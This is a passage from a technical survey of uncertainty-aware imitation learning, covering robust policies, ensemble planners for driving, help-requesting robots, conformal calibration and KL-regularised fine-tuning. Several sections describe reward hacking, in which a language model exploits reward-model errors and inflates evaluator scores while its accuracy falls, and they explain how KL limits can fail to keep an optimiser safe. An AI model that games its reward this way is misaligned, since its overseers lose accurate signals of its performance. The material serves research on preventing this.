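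In one experiment, a factory had to decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Not replacing them had a low average cost, but the distribution of possible costs had a long tail. The policy that optimized mean return never replaced anything. At λ = 0, with CVaR over the worst 1%, the policy replaced parts with some probability in the middle stages and always in the last. Brown and colleagues report that intermediate values of λ greatly improved tail performance for a small loss of mean return.

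In a gridworld experiment, the most cautious policy depended on the choice of score ψ. The single demonstration crossed only white cells, which left the penalty for red cells uncertain. The most cautious policy avoided red cells completely when ψ was the margin over the demonstrator, but took a shortcut through one when ψ was the return itself. White cells might also carry a high penalty, and a shorter route would then limit the total. For a van that must not do worse than its human driver, the margin is the more natural choice.

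In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) extended the method to continuous control with unknown dynamics. Their version, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward and gives extra weight to the rewards under which the policy does worst. At λ = 0.8 with CVaR over the worst 5%, a reward in the tail gets six times the weight it would have outside the tail.

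They first gave the agents a known prior over rewards. In pole-balancing and navigation tasks, lower values of λ improved the tail and reduced the mean return, as expected. However, optimising only the tail (λ = 0) could be unstable, and in the navigation task it gave a worse tail and a lower mean return than λ = 0.2.

When rewards were learned from a few human preferences, caution raised performance under the true reward. In one task, a robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border region, and it learned from three pairs of ranked demonstrations. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 3.4 for behavioural cloning, the next best method, and 1.6 for an agent that maximised the mean of the same kind of posterior. The mean reward was about as high for being in the white area as for collecting rubbish, so that agent had little reason to collect any. Many sampled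 rewards gave the white area a negative value, so a policy that also had to do well under those rewards could not just stay there.

Another experiment introduced a distribution shift. The demonstrations never showed a robot arm entering a certain region, and in the new task that region sometimes lay between the arm and its target. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per episode there, compared with 13.5 for the agent that maximised the mean. Both spent about 100 steps at the target, though this result comes from only three random seeds and has a large spread. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL averaged a score of 23.9, while no other method averaged above 1.7.

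Javed and colleagues report the best value of λ for the rubbish and boxing tasks, which was 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Choosing λ this way requires knowing how well each policy actually performs. The designers also supplied the features, including one for the uncertain region. If the arm had encountered a hazard that no feature described, none of the sampled rewards would have accounted for it.

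### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models often face the same problem on a larger scale. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. Unusual answers are a form of distribution shift for the reward model, and training pushes the language model towards the ones that score too highly.

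A Bayesian reward model keeps a posterior over its weights. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes how to use the uncertainty in this posterior as a penalty during reinforcement learning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same kind of penalty in best-of-N sampling, where the language model generates N answers and returns the one with the highest penalised score. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which Laplace approximations reduced over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling.

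Ensembles also have theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining reward models mitigates reward hacking. It also shows that the true reward after training falls further below the ideal as the reward model's error grows and as the KL penalty towards the original model weakens. It is less clear which uncertainty estimate to use. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several and found that the best one varied from case to case, but it did not train language models on the resulting rewards.

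Ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, mainly because their members tend to make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles generalised better than single reward models, especially when the members differed in their pretraining and not just in their fine-tuning, but that some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members had similar error patterns.

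Correlated errors limit how much an ensemble can help. If the errors of M reward models have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/M times that of one model. With ρ = 0.5, four models reduce the variance to 62.5% of a single model's, and no number of models can reduce it below 50%. A penalty for disagreement also misses errors that the models share.

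In a more recent experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a language model with the average score that four evaluators from different model families gave its solutions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first but fell with longer training, while the average score kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, and averaging lets a very high score from one evaluator offset a low score from another. Using the lowest of the four scores would prevent this offsetting, but it would still reward a wrong solution that all four evaluators score highly.

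## Imitation with ensembles: choosing plans and asking the expert

An imitator can also choose its actions by scoring each plan with several models and using the lowest score. Each model in the ensemble estimates how likely an expert would be to follow the plan. If the models disagree, the imitator can look for a plan that all of them rate reasonably well, or hand control to a person. It has to respond early, because small copying errors grow.

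### How copying errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the standard bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced DAgger. Suppose a cloned policy π errs with probability ε in the states that the expert π_E visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The expected total cost J over T steps then satisfies

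J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε

Time off course grows roughly with the square of the trip's length because errors persist. If a cloned policy has a 0.1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovers, it spends an average of 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step trip and 18.8 in a 200-step trip, so doubling the length almost quadruples the time off course.

DAgger replaces the T²ε bound with roughly uTε. Here ε is the error in the states the learner itself visits, and u is the most total reward that one mistake can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. As with the DAgger bound for hidden contexts, this is an improvement only if mistakes are recoverable, since u can otherwise be as large as T.

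Errors in continuous actions, such as steering and braking, can grow much faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which disturbances die out on their own. Even there, a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The demonstrations don't show which of two systems the learner is controlling, and copying the expert for one system destabilises the other. Doing nothing would keep either system stable, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a problem, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any learned policy.

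Simchowitz and colleagues also found that some popular robot policies suffer less from this problem. These include policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) and diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two of these remedies.

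All these results assume that the environment stays the same. A new type of road puts even an accurate clone in states that appeared in no demonstration.

### Scoring a plan with several models

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) address this problem in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), works as follows:

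1. Train K models on separate resamples of the demonstrations. Model k gives the probability density qₖ(y | x) that an expert with sensor readings x would follow the plan y, a sequence of future positions.
2. Score a candidate plan under all K models and combine the scores by their mean or their minimum.
3. Search for the plan with the highest combined score, including a term for ending near the destination G.
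4. Steer, accelerate and brake towards the next position in the plan with an ordinary controller, then plan again.

The two versions of the objective are

Mean: max_y [ (1/K) Σₖ ln qₖ(y | x) + ln p(G | y) ]

Minimum: max_y [ minₖ ln qₖ(y | x) + ln p(G | y) ]

Disagreement about a plan y is the variance of ln qₖ(y | x) across the K models. As with other ensembles, the models are used as approximate draws from a posterior.

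Suppose the van reaches its first roundabout. Three models score three plans that all end at the correct exit:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −9 | −11 | −7 | −11 | 18.7 |
| Round it at normal speed | −3 | −2 | −7 | −4 | −7 | 4.7 |
| Round it slowly | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

A planner that used only model 1 would drive straight across the island. A planner that picked the plan with the highest mean score across the models would go round at normal speed. One that picked the plan with the highest minimum score would go round slowly, because none of that plan's scores is very low.

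The mean rule averages log probabilities, so one tiny probability counts heavily against a plan. This makes it more cautious than an ordinary Bayesian model average, which averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Under the Bayesian average, the three plans would score −2.1, −2.8 and −5, and the van would cross the island, because model 1's high probability outweighs the tiny ones from the other two.

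Like other worst-case rules, the minimum can reject a good plan because of one badly trained model. Filos and colleagues suggest CVaR as a less strict alternative. Both scores measure how closely a plan resembles the expert's driving, so they indicate safety only to the extent that the expert drove safely and the models extrapolate sensibly.

Performance also depends on how the planner searches for plans. Filos and colleagues optimise each plan by gradient steps. Choosing from a library of 64 typical expert trajectories instead was 20 times faster and worked as well on familiar roads, but it was of little use on unfamiliar ones, where a cautious score can't help if the library contains no suitable plan.

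### Results on unfamiliar roads

To test RIP, Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in the CARLA driving simulator. The models learned from a rule-based autopilot in one simulated town. They then drove through a busy town and on hills, roundabouts and turns at unusual angles, which the training town did not have. The table gives the percentage (with standard error) of runs that reached the destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

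| Method | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74 ± 11 | 70 ± 11 | 20 ± 9 | 47 ± 15 |
| Ensemble, highest score | 69 ± 9 | 75 ± 0 | 6 ± 10 | 51 ± 21 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 84 ± 14 | 98 ± 8 | 38 ± 6 | 65 ± 23 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87 ± 14 | 88 ± 13 | 42 ± 6 | 63 ± 5 |
| Imitator given the simulator's true state | 3 ± 6 | 5 ± 11 | 0 ± 0 | 65 ± 8 |

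The mean and minimum rules beat the single model in every column, but the standard errors are large. On abnormal turns, the minimum rule's 13-point advantage is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 18 points. The evidence is stronger for the minimum rule on roundabouts and the mean rule on hills, where the gains are about twice their standard errors. Neither rule is clearly better than the other. Even with the minimum rule, 58% of roundabout runs failed.

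The planner in the highest-score row also used several models, but it accepted any plan that one of them rated highly, and it succeeded on only 6% of roundabout runs. The improvement therefore depended on giving weight to the low scores, not just on having several models.

The imitator in the last row used a different method and received the simulator's record of the scene instead of sensor readings. It did well in the busy town but almost always failed on new road shapes. Perfect perception did not make up for its lack of training on those roads, just as knowing the true gravity did not help agents that had never trained at that gravity.

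Filos and colleagues also tested RIP on nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. In Boston, the paths RIP predicted with the minimum rule were on average about 10% closer to the driver's actual path than a single model's were. The test used new recordings but no controlled change in conditions, and no car followed the predictions.

### Disagreement as a warning

When no plan is good, a useful system would at least detect the danger in time. Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each method and checked its uncertainty four seconds before impact. Disagreement among RIP's models was a useful warning sign, but the probability the single model assigned to its plan was not. They show this in a plot and give no detection rate. A van travelling at 50 km/h covers 56 metres in four seconds, which is enough distance to stop on a dry road.

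AdaRIP, the adaptive version of RIP, hands control to the expert when the models' disagreement about the chosen plan exceeds a threshold, then trains the models on the expert's response. On the tasks where RIP had done worst, the success rate rose as these demonstrations accumulated. The simulator's autopilot served as the expert, so the test did not include the time a human driver needs to look up and take the wheel. Filos and colleagues warn that such updates can need many demonstrations and can make the models forget what they had learned.

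### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces needless calls but misses more failures. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 van trips would fail without help. The uncertainty score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 on trips that would go well and 2 on trips that would fail. The van calls the dispatcher if the score exceeds the threshold. The last two columns give the total cost of missed failures and needless calls, with each needless call costing 1.

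| Threshold | Missed failures | Needless calls | Total if a failure costs 10 | Total if a failure costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 475 | 486 | 589 |
| 1 | 8 | 151 | 230 | 944 |
| 2 | 25 | 22 | 272 | 2,522 |

The middle threshold is best if a failure is as bad as 10 calls, and the lowest is best if a failure is as bad as 100. AdaRIP's designers instead choose an acceptable share of missed failures and find the threshold that achieves it on validation data. Allowing 5% here would require a threshold of 0.36 and produce 343 needless calls.

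*Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks* (Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues, 2019) sets the threshold relative to past experience. The imitator takes a short history of recent steps as input to infer hidden properties such as a robot's mass. It requests demonstrations when its uncertainty, averaged over several steps, exceeds c times its average uncertainty in the contexts it has already trained on. In simulation, a moderate number of requests brought its reward close to that of a learner that requested demonstrations in every context. Lowering c led to more requests but little extra reward.

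Another experiment tested the uncertainty estimates on a real pendulum, which a motor had to swing up and balance with different weights attached. Higher uncertainty went with lower reward. Training used one weight and testing used five runs for each weight, so the results are better evidence for the direction of this relationship than for any particular threshold.

### Doubt and discrepancy

An expert who is already watching provides another signal, which is how far the learner's proposed action differs from the expert's. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) combine this discrepancy with ensemble variance, which they call doubt, in *EnsembleDAgger*. The learner controls the robot during training only if both conditions hold:

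‖ā − a_E‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

Here ā and σ² are the mean and variance of the ensemble's proposed actions, a_E is the expert's action, and τ and χ are thresholds.

For example, suppose five networks propose turning the wheel by 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5 degrees. Their mean is 3 and their variance is 1.2. If the expert would turn it by 3.5 degrees, the squared discrepancy is 0.25. With both thresholds at 1, the expert keeps control because the variance is too high, which means the close match may be luck.

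When Menda and colleagues trained a controller to balance a simulated pendulum, the discrepancy rule alone let the learner act in scattered and often dangerous states where it happened to agree with the expert. The doubt rule kept it near states that the expert had already labelled. On HalfCheetah, the doubt rule also produced a better learner for the same loss of performance during training.

The combined rule limits the risk to the robot while it learns, but it doesn't save the expert's time, because the expert has to supply an action at every step (*CubeDAgger*, 2025). Menda and colleagues give no method for choosing the two thresholds, and they acknowledge that relying on doubt means assuming that familiar states are safe. Doubt would be low on a narrow bridge that the expert crosses on every trip, even though a small steering error there could be fatal.

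### Calibration when conditions change

A threshold that works on the validation data may not work on the road. Suppose the van moves to a district with unfamiliar but harmless road markings, which add 1 to the score of every trip that would go well. At a threshold of 1, the number of needless calls rises from 151 to 475. If instead the models start to make the same mistakes, so that the mean score of failing trips falls from 2 to 1, the number of failures missed at that threshold rises from 8 to 25.

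One remedy is to correct the uncertainty estimate during use. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) do this with ConformalDAgger, the method they propose in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*. It places an interval around each action a that the policy proposes, in the simplest case from a − q to a + q. Whenever the expert supplies an action, it updates the half-width by

q ← q + (γ/p)(err − α)

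where err is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the target share of misses, γ is the step size and p is the probability of receiving an answer at that step. At α = 0.1, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so q settles where about one action in ten falls outside. The robot asks for help when the interval grows beyond a set size.

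This method needs no prior or posterior. Zhao and colleagues prove that the share of misses approaches the target α in the long run for any sequence of situations, but the guarantee is weak for short runs. If the expert answers at every step, errors are at most 1 and γ = 0.05, the bound allows the share of misses to differ from α by 21 percentage points after 100 steps and by 2 after 1,000. The simulated tasks lasted at most 100 steps. The guarantee also covers only the interval, not the robot's safety, and the designers still had to hand-tune the interval size that triggers a call to the expert.

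In the simulation, a robot carried a cup to a goal that the expert changed partway through the experiment. With ConformalDAgger, the share of steps on which the expert intervened rose immediately from about 20% to 60%, while with EnsembleDAgger it stayed near 30%. A change in the expert's goal doesn't make an ensemble trained on old demonstrations disagree in familiar states. When the robot's starting position changed instead, the two methods performed about equally well. ConformalDAgger's clear advantage was therefore in detecting a change in the expert, which is a different problem from detecting a change in the environment, such as ice.

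Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real robot arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. After 50 demonstrations of straight wiping, the human expert switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger then queried the expert much more than before, while EnsembleDAgger queried only slightly more. After retraining, the arm followed a more distinct zigzag with ConformalDAgger than with EnsembleDAgger.

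### When nobody can supply the right answer

Online correction needs someone to provide correct actions during use, but a robot climbing stairs alone has nobody to mark the right path. Running a large ensemble may also slow it down too much. Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) designed *ELLIPSE* for this situation. A single network takes a laser scan and predicts five waypoints, half a metre apart. It also predicts the parameters of a probability distribution around each waypoint, from which the robot computes an elliptical region that should contain the correct waypoint 90% of the time.

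The network learns its uncertainty from its errors on the training data, so it can predict low uncertainty even when an unfamiliar scan leads to a larger error. To counter this, Dong and colleagues augment the training data with scans as they would look if the robot were up to 20 centimetres to the side or turned by up to 30 degrees, paired with waypoints that lead back to the demonstrated path. Then they measure on separate staircases how often the predicted regions contain the correct waypoint, and resize the regions accordingly.

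The table shows the results for robots climbing two more staircases. Coverage is the range over the five waypoints, and the area is for the last region.

| Training | Calibration | Coverage of the 90% regions | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented | Augmented data | 84–92% | 0.88 m² |
| Ordinary | Ordinary data | 49–73% | 0.69 m² |
| Ordinary | Augmented data | 73–91% | 1.52 m² |
| Ordinary | Online, using the correct waypoints | 86–88% | 1.22 m² |

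With ordinary training and calibration, some of the nominal 90% regions contained the correct waypoint only about half the time. Calibrating on altered viewpoints closed much of this gap in coverage but made the regions about twice as large. Training on those viewpoints as well gave good coverage with much smaller regions. The method assumes that errors on the calibration staircases resemble those on later staircases, so a new sensor fault could still make it overconfident.

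In a separate test of a real four-legged robot on four unfamiliar staircases, a person had to intervene once with augmented training and eight times without it. The path planner ignored the predicted uncertainty in this test, so the improvement came from better waypoints. In one example, when Dong and colleagues let the planner use the uncertainty from the network trained without augmentation, the robot still hit a handrail because the network predicted low uncertainty for a wrong path.

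### Warnings from large robot policies

Training several copies is even less attractive for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers therefore look for warning signs in a single model. *SentryVLA* (2026) draws several candidate action sequences for the same scene and chooses the one with the lowest predicted risk of deviation. A second module monitors the policy's internal activity to detect abnormal situations. Neither requires retraining the policy.

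Other work on failure detection uses different signals or different data. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) derives the uncertainty from perturbations. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses calibrated probes of the model's internal representations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) addresses robots with no recorded failures to learn from.

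The spread among several actions from one model differs from ensemble disagreement. A diffusion policy can produce varied actions because experts solved the task in several ways, and nearly identical actions because the demonstrations looked alike at that point. In the whiteboard experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured EnsembleDAgger's uncertainty by drawing three actions from one diffusion policy. They suspect EnsembleDAgger missed the change to a zigzag because the demonstrations varied little while the sponge touched the board.

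A detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate and the frequency of failures. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of successful runs. If half of 1,000 runs fail, it raises 500 alarms, of which 450 are correct. If only 5% fail, it raises 140 alarms, of which 45 are correct. A detector tested on a difficult benchmark may therefore produce a much higher share of false alarms in routine work, where failures are rarer.

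### Learning when to stop

None of these warnings guarantees that the robot will stop before it makes a serious mistake in a changed environment. *Learning When to Stop* provides this guarantee for imitation under arbitrary changes in dynamics. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, first collects every policy in a given class that reproduces all the demonstrations. It then picks one of them to act and a small set of others as validators. The robot follows the acting policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

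A few validators are enough because of a symmetry argument. Suppose the expert's policy and K validators were all drawn at random from the same distribution. Each would be equally likely to be the first to depart from the acting policy, so the expert would depart before all the validators with probability at most 1/(K + 1). With 19 validators, this probability is at most 5%. The proof extends this to an expert whose policy is unknown by treating the choice of validators as a game against the least favourable policy that fits the demonstrations.

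The method guarantees that the robot rarely stops in the original environment and that, in the changed one, its expected cost before stopping is at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same steps. With n demonstrations and n recordings from the changed environment, both the stopping rate and the extra cost, as a share of the largest possible cost, shrink roughly in proportion to √(ln|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. This rate has no separate term for the number of steps in a trip.

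The constants are large, as in most results of this kind. For a class of a million policies, far fewer than a neural network can represent, the theorem allows up to 140 validators at 95% confidence with about 39,000 trips of each type. It then limits stopping to 10% of trips in the original environment and the extra cost to 35% of the maximum in the changed one.

The recordings need not include the experts' actions, so dashcam footage of skilled drivers on icy roads could serve, provided it shows all the state information the policy uses. The designer still has to know about the change in advance and find experts who have already coped with it. Unless the change is small, the guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot stops under the new conditions, so a van that stopped at the first bend on every icy morning would satisfy it.

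Stopping is not always safe, so a second version of the theorem has the expert take over where the learner stops, and counts the cost of the whole trip. If the learner left the van halfway into a skid, the expert's later costs would count against the learner. This version suits a car with a human driver on board.

The guarantee weakens if no policy in the class matches the expert exactly. Let Δ be the probability that the best available policy departs from the expert at some point in a trip, measured in whichever environment makes this more likely. Both bounds include a term that grows with √Δ, so a mismatch of 1% can contribute an error of around 10%.

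*Learning When to Stop* also describes a small experiment with a simulated moon lander, using 30 demonstrations without wind and 30 recordings with it. The experimenters drew candidate validators from an approximate Bayesian posterior over policies and kept the three that disagreed most with the acting policy on the windy recordings. The theorem does not cover this shortcut. Because the policies were stochastic, the lander handed over to the expert when the accumulated difference between the policies' action probabilities passed a threshold. With a suitable threshold, it almost never handed over in still air but did so reliably in wind. Higher thresholds delayed the handover, and performance in wind worsened towards that of a clone that never asks for help.

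## Reinforcement learning that starts from or stays close to a Bayesian imitator

An imitator that copies its expert, or stops and asks for help, can at best match the expert. To surpass the expert, designers often clone it first and then improve the clone by reinforcement learning. The clone's uncertainty affects which new actions the learner will try. If the designer requires the finished policy to stay close to the clone, the uncertainty also affects how far that policy can stray.

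### Imitate first, then optimise

Language models are the best-known case. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers, then train it to maximise a reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective for the second stage:

max_π E[ r(x, y) − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π_ref the imitator and β the strength of the penalty, which limits reward hacking. The best policy for this objective is

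π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference towards high reward. Suppose a careful driver takes the hill fast on one morning in ten, and driving fast earns 1 more unit of reward than driving slowly. With β = 1, the best policy drives fast on 23% of mornings, and with β = 0.1 it almost always does. If the driver never drove fast, the policy never would either, whatever the reward.

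Staying near the clone also reduces the number of trial episodes needed. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that the final policy falls short of the best one by at most the sum of three terms: the expert's shortfall, the optimiser's error, and β times KL(expert ‖ clone). With a suitable β, the number of trial episodes in the bound is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The last term is infinite unless the clone gives some probability to everything the expert does.

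### Which recent recipes keep the penalty

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that all cutting-edge language models used a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model, and they repeated this in the version published in July 2025. Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 are more varied.

Some keep a conventional penalty. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalytic materials, penalises divergence from its supervised version to prevent degraded language and exploitative outputs. *Euston* (2026), which aims to reduce sycophancy in mathematics, sets β to only 0.001. If such a penalty counts the divergence over a whole answer, a reward of 1 pays for 1,000 nats, which is hardly a restraint. (KL divergence comes in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2. One nat is 1.44 bits.)

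Other methods change the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the penalty kept the model's outputs varied but could come to dominate training, so it periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something similar. The baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch, and without that penalty it collapsed when rewards were sparse. A moving reference makes training more stable, but it does not keep the final policy close to the original imitator, because small changes can add up to a large one.

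A few papers drop the penalty altogether. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open language model, found that the best penalty strength depends on the domain and that a weak penalty or none can help in mathematics. One likely reason is that a program can check many mathematical answers, which leaves fewer errors in the reward to exploit. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing the penalty made little difference in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. *APO* (2025), however, found that without the penalty, the reasoning of a model that handles images and text improved faster at first but later declined, and the model did worse on general benchmarks.

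The penalty is therefore still common but no longer universal, and many current versions are too weak or shift too much to serve as a safety limit.

### A reference that is too sure

A fixed reference can also do harm where the expert gave no demonstrations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied robots whose cloned policy outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions. Its variance should grow away from the demonstrations, but in their tests it fell almost to zero there. The divergence of a policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ from a reference with μ₀ and σ₀ is

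KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

Suppose the right action lies 0.5 from the reference's mean, and the policy is centered on the right action with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its divergence from the reference is 1.9 nats if the reference has a variance of 1, 12.5 if the variance is 0.01, and 128 if it is 0.001. If the reference is overconfident, the penalty forces the robot to stay close to the reference's mean action even when that action is only a guess.

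Rudner and colleagues replaced the cloned network with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model over functions whose posterior variance grows with distance from the data. To isolate the effect of the variance, they compared reference policies that shared the same mean and differed only in variance. The mean alone opened a door with a simulated hand about 80% of the time. With the Gaussian process variance, reinforcement learning raised success to nearly 100%. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, success never exceeded 20% and eventually declined. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 did not prevent this.

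On HalfCheetah, ensembles and dropout did well with 15 demonstrations. The Gaussian process did as well with one demonstration as with 15. Its main drawback is computation time. With 15,000 data points, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. These experiments measured how well the robot learned in an unchanged environment and did not test how it coped with a new one.

### Posterior behavioural cloning

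Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, apply the same idea to the policy from which reinforcement learning starts. If the expert visited state s a total of T(s) times and took action a on T(s, a) of those visits, plain cloning gives that action the probability T(s, a)/T(s). Under a uniform prior, this is the most probable hypothesis about the expert. The average over the whole posterior is instead

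π_post(a | s) = (T(s, a) + 1) / (T(s) + A)

where A is the number of possible actions. Suppose there are five actions and the expert takes the same one every time:

| Identical observations | Plain clone: seen action | Plain clone: each other action | Posterior: seen action | Posterior: each other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| 400 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.0025 |

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* arrives at the same formula for its reference policy by adding a logarithmic regulariser to cloning.

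Wagenmaker and colleagues say that a policy π covers the expert π_E with parameter γ if, in every state and at every step,

π(a | s) ≥ γ π_E(a | s) for every action a

The learner then needs at most about 1/γ times as many samples as the expert to produce any of the expert's actions. Plain cloning can assign zero probability to some of those actions. If an expert brakes in a certain state one time in ten, there is a 66% chance that four demonstrations of that state will include no braking. If they don't, the clone never brakes there, and reinforcement learning that only tries the clone's actions can't discover that braking helps.

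Their failure theorem shows that, for any ε up to 1/8, there are problems in which a clone trained on fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations has at least an even chance of ruling out every policy within ε of the expert's return. No amount of practising with the clone fixes this. At ε = 0.01 the threshold is only five demonstrations, so the theorem matters mainly for small datasets and rarely visited states.

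Adding the same amount of noise in every state would restore coverage, but it would also disturb the policy where the expert's behaviour is well known. If 1% of actions were random, 63% of 100-step trips would include at least one. Posterior cloning adds randomness only where the learner is uncertain, which is also the aim of LEEP's disagreement penalty. The plain clone may well be wrong in those states, so the extra randomness does little harm.

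Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that a suitable mixture of the clone and the posterior policy has the same form of bound on return as plain cloning. For actions the expert takes rarely, the mixture's coverage is about 1/(A + H), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps. No method with the clone's guarantee can achieve coverage much better than 1/A. The mixture gives unseen actions much less probability than the posterior policy does. On a 100-step trip, the posterior policy's weight in the mixture is at most 1%, so an action absent from four observations would have a probability of about 0.001 instead of 1/9.

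Robots have continuous actions and rarely visit the same state twice, so the practical version replaces counts with an ensemble:

1. Train a bootstrap ensemble of networks to predict the expert's action.
2. At each demonstrated state, compute the covariance of the networks' predictions.
3. Whenever a demonstration appears in training, add fresh Gaussian noise with that covariance to its action.
4. Train a single diffusion policy on the noisy actions, then improve it by reinforcement learning.

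In a simple Gaussian case, where the expert's actions have a known variance of 1 and the prior on their mean also has variance 1, the standard deviation of the added noise falls from 0.45 after four observations to 0.05 after 400. The algorithm adds noise only at demonstrated states, so behaviour in unfamiliar states still depends on how the network generalises.

### Results on simulated and real robots

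Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method on Robomimic and Libero, two sets of simulated manipulation tasks. In one comparison, they ran each policy 2,000 times on a task and trained a value function on the successes and failures. The robot then sampled several actions at each step and took the one with the highest value. The table shows success rates in percent before and after this improvement.

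| Tasks | Plain clone | Clone with uniform noise | Posterior clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero, 16 tasks | 22.2 → 36.3 | 20.9 → 47.6 | 23.5 → 63.4 |
| Robomimic Lift | 71.0 → 68.1 | 68.0 → 76.1 | 69.7 → 81.3 |
| Robomimic Can | 43.1 → 76.9 | 42.3 → 82.4 | 44.7 → 84.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 17.9 → 54.4 | 17.8 → 54.2 | 18.1 → 56.8 |

The three policies started about equally good, so the posterior clone's extra randomness did not visibly hurt its initial performance. On Libero, uniform noise accounted for about 40% of the posterior clone's final advantage over the plain clone. On Square, the differences were within the margin of error, although posterior cloning clearly helped there with two other reinforcement learning methods.

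The test on a real robot arm used ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, followed by 100 practice runs per task. On the corn task, the plain clone improved from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, and the posterior clone from 7 to 13. The arm also had to pick up a banana, which appeared in no demonstration. On that task, the plain clone improved from 2 to 10 and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. With 20 trials each, chance alone would produce final gaps this large about one time in 40 on the corn task and about one time in ten on the banana task. The banana is a mild distribution shift, and the robot could practise on it before the test.

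In Lift, the gain came from having a wider choice of actions at test time, not from more varied practice data. A value function trained on the plain clone's practice data worked just as well when it was used to choose among the posterior clone's actions (83% success, against 81% with the posterior clone's own practice data). Success was 29% when a value function trained on the posterior clone's practice data was used to choose among the plain clone's actions.

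### What an optimiser can do with the leftover probability

The reward on these robot tasks was success, so finding new ways to earn it was good. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose reward is slightly wrong, so that earning nearly the maximum is dangerous. The designer tries to keep the agent safe by limiting its KL divergence from a Bayesian imitator of people who would never do the dangerous thing.

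A policy can satisfy a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator and still diverge greatly from the expert. Training an imitator makes KL(expert ‖ imitator) small, which means that the imitator gives reasonable probability to the actions the expert takes. Safety requires KL(policy ‖ expert) to be small, so that the policy avoids actions the expert would never take. If the imitator and the policy both give such an action a probability of one in a million, the policy's divergence from the imitator can be zero while its divergence from the expert is infinite.

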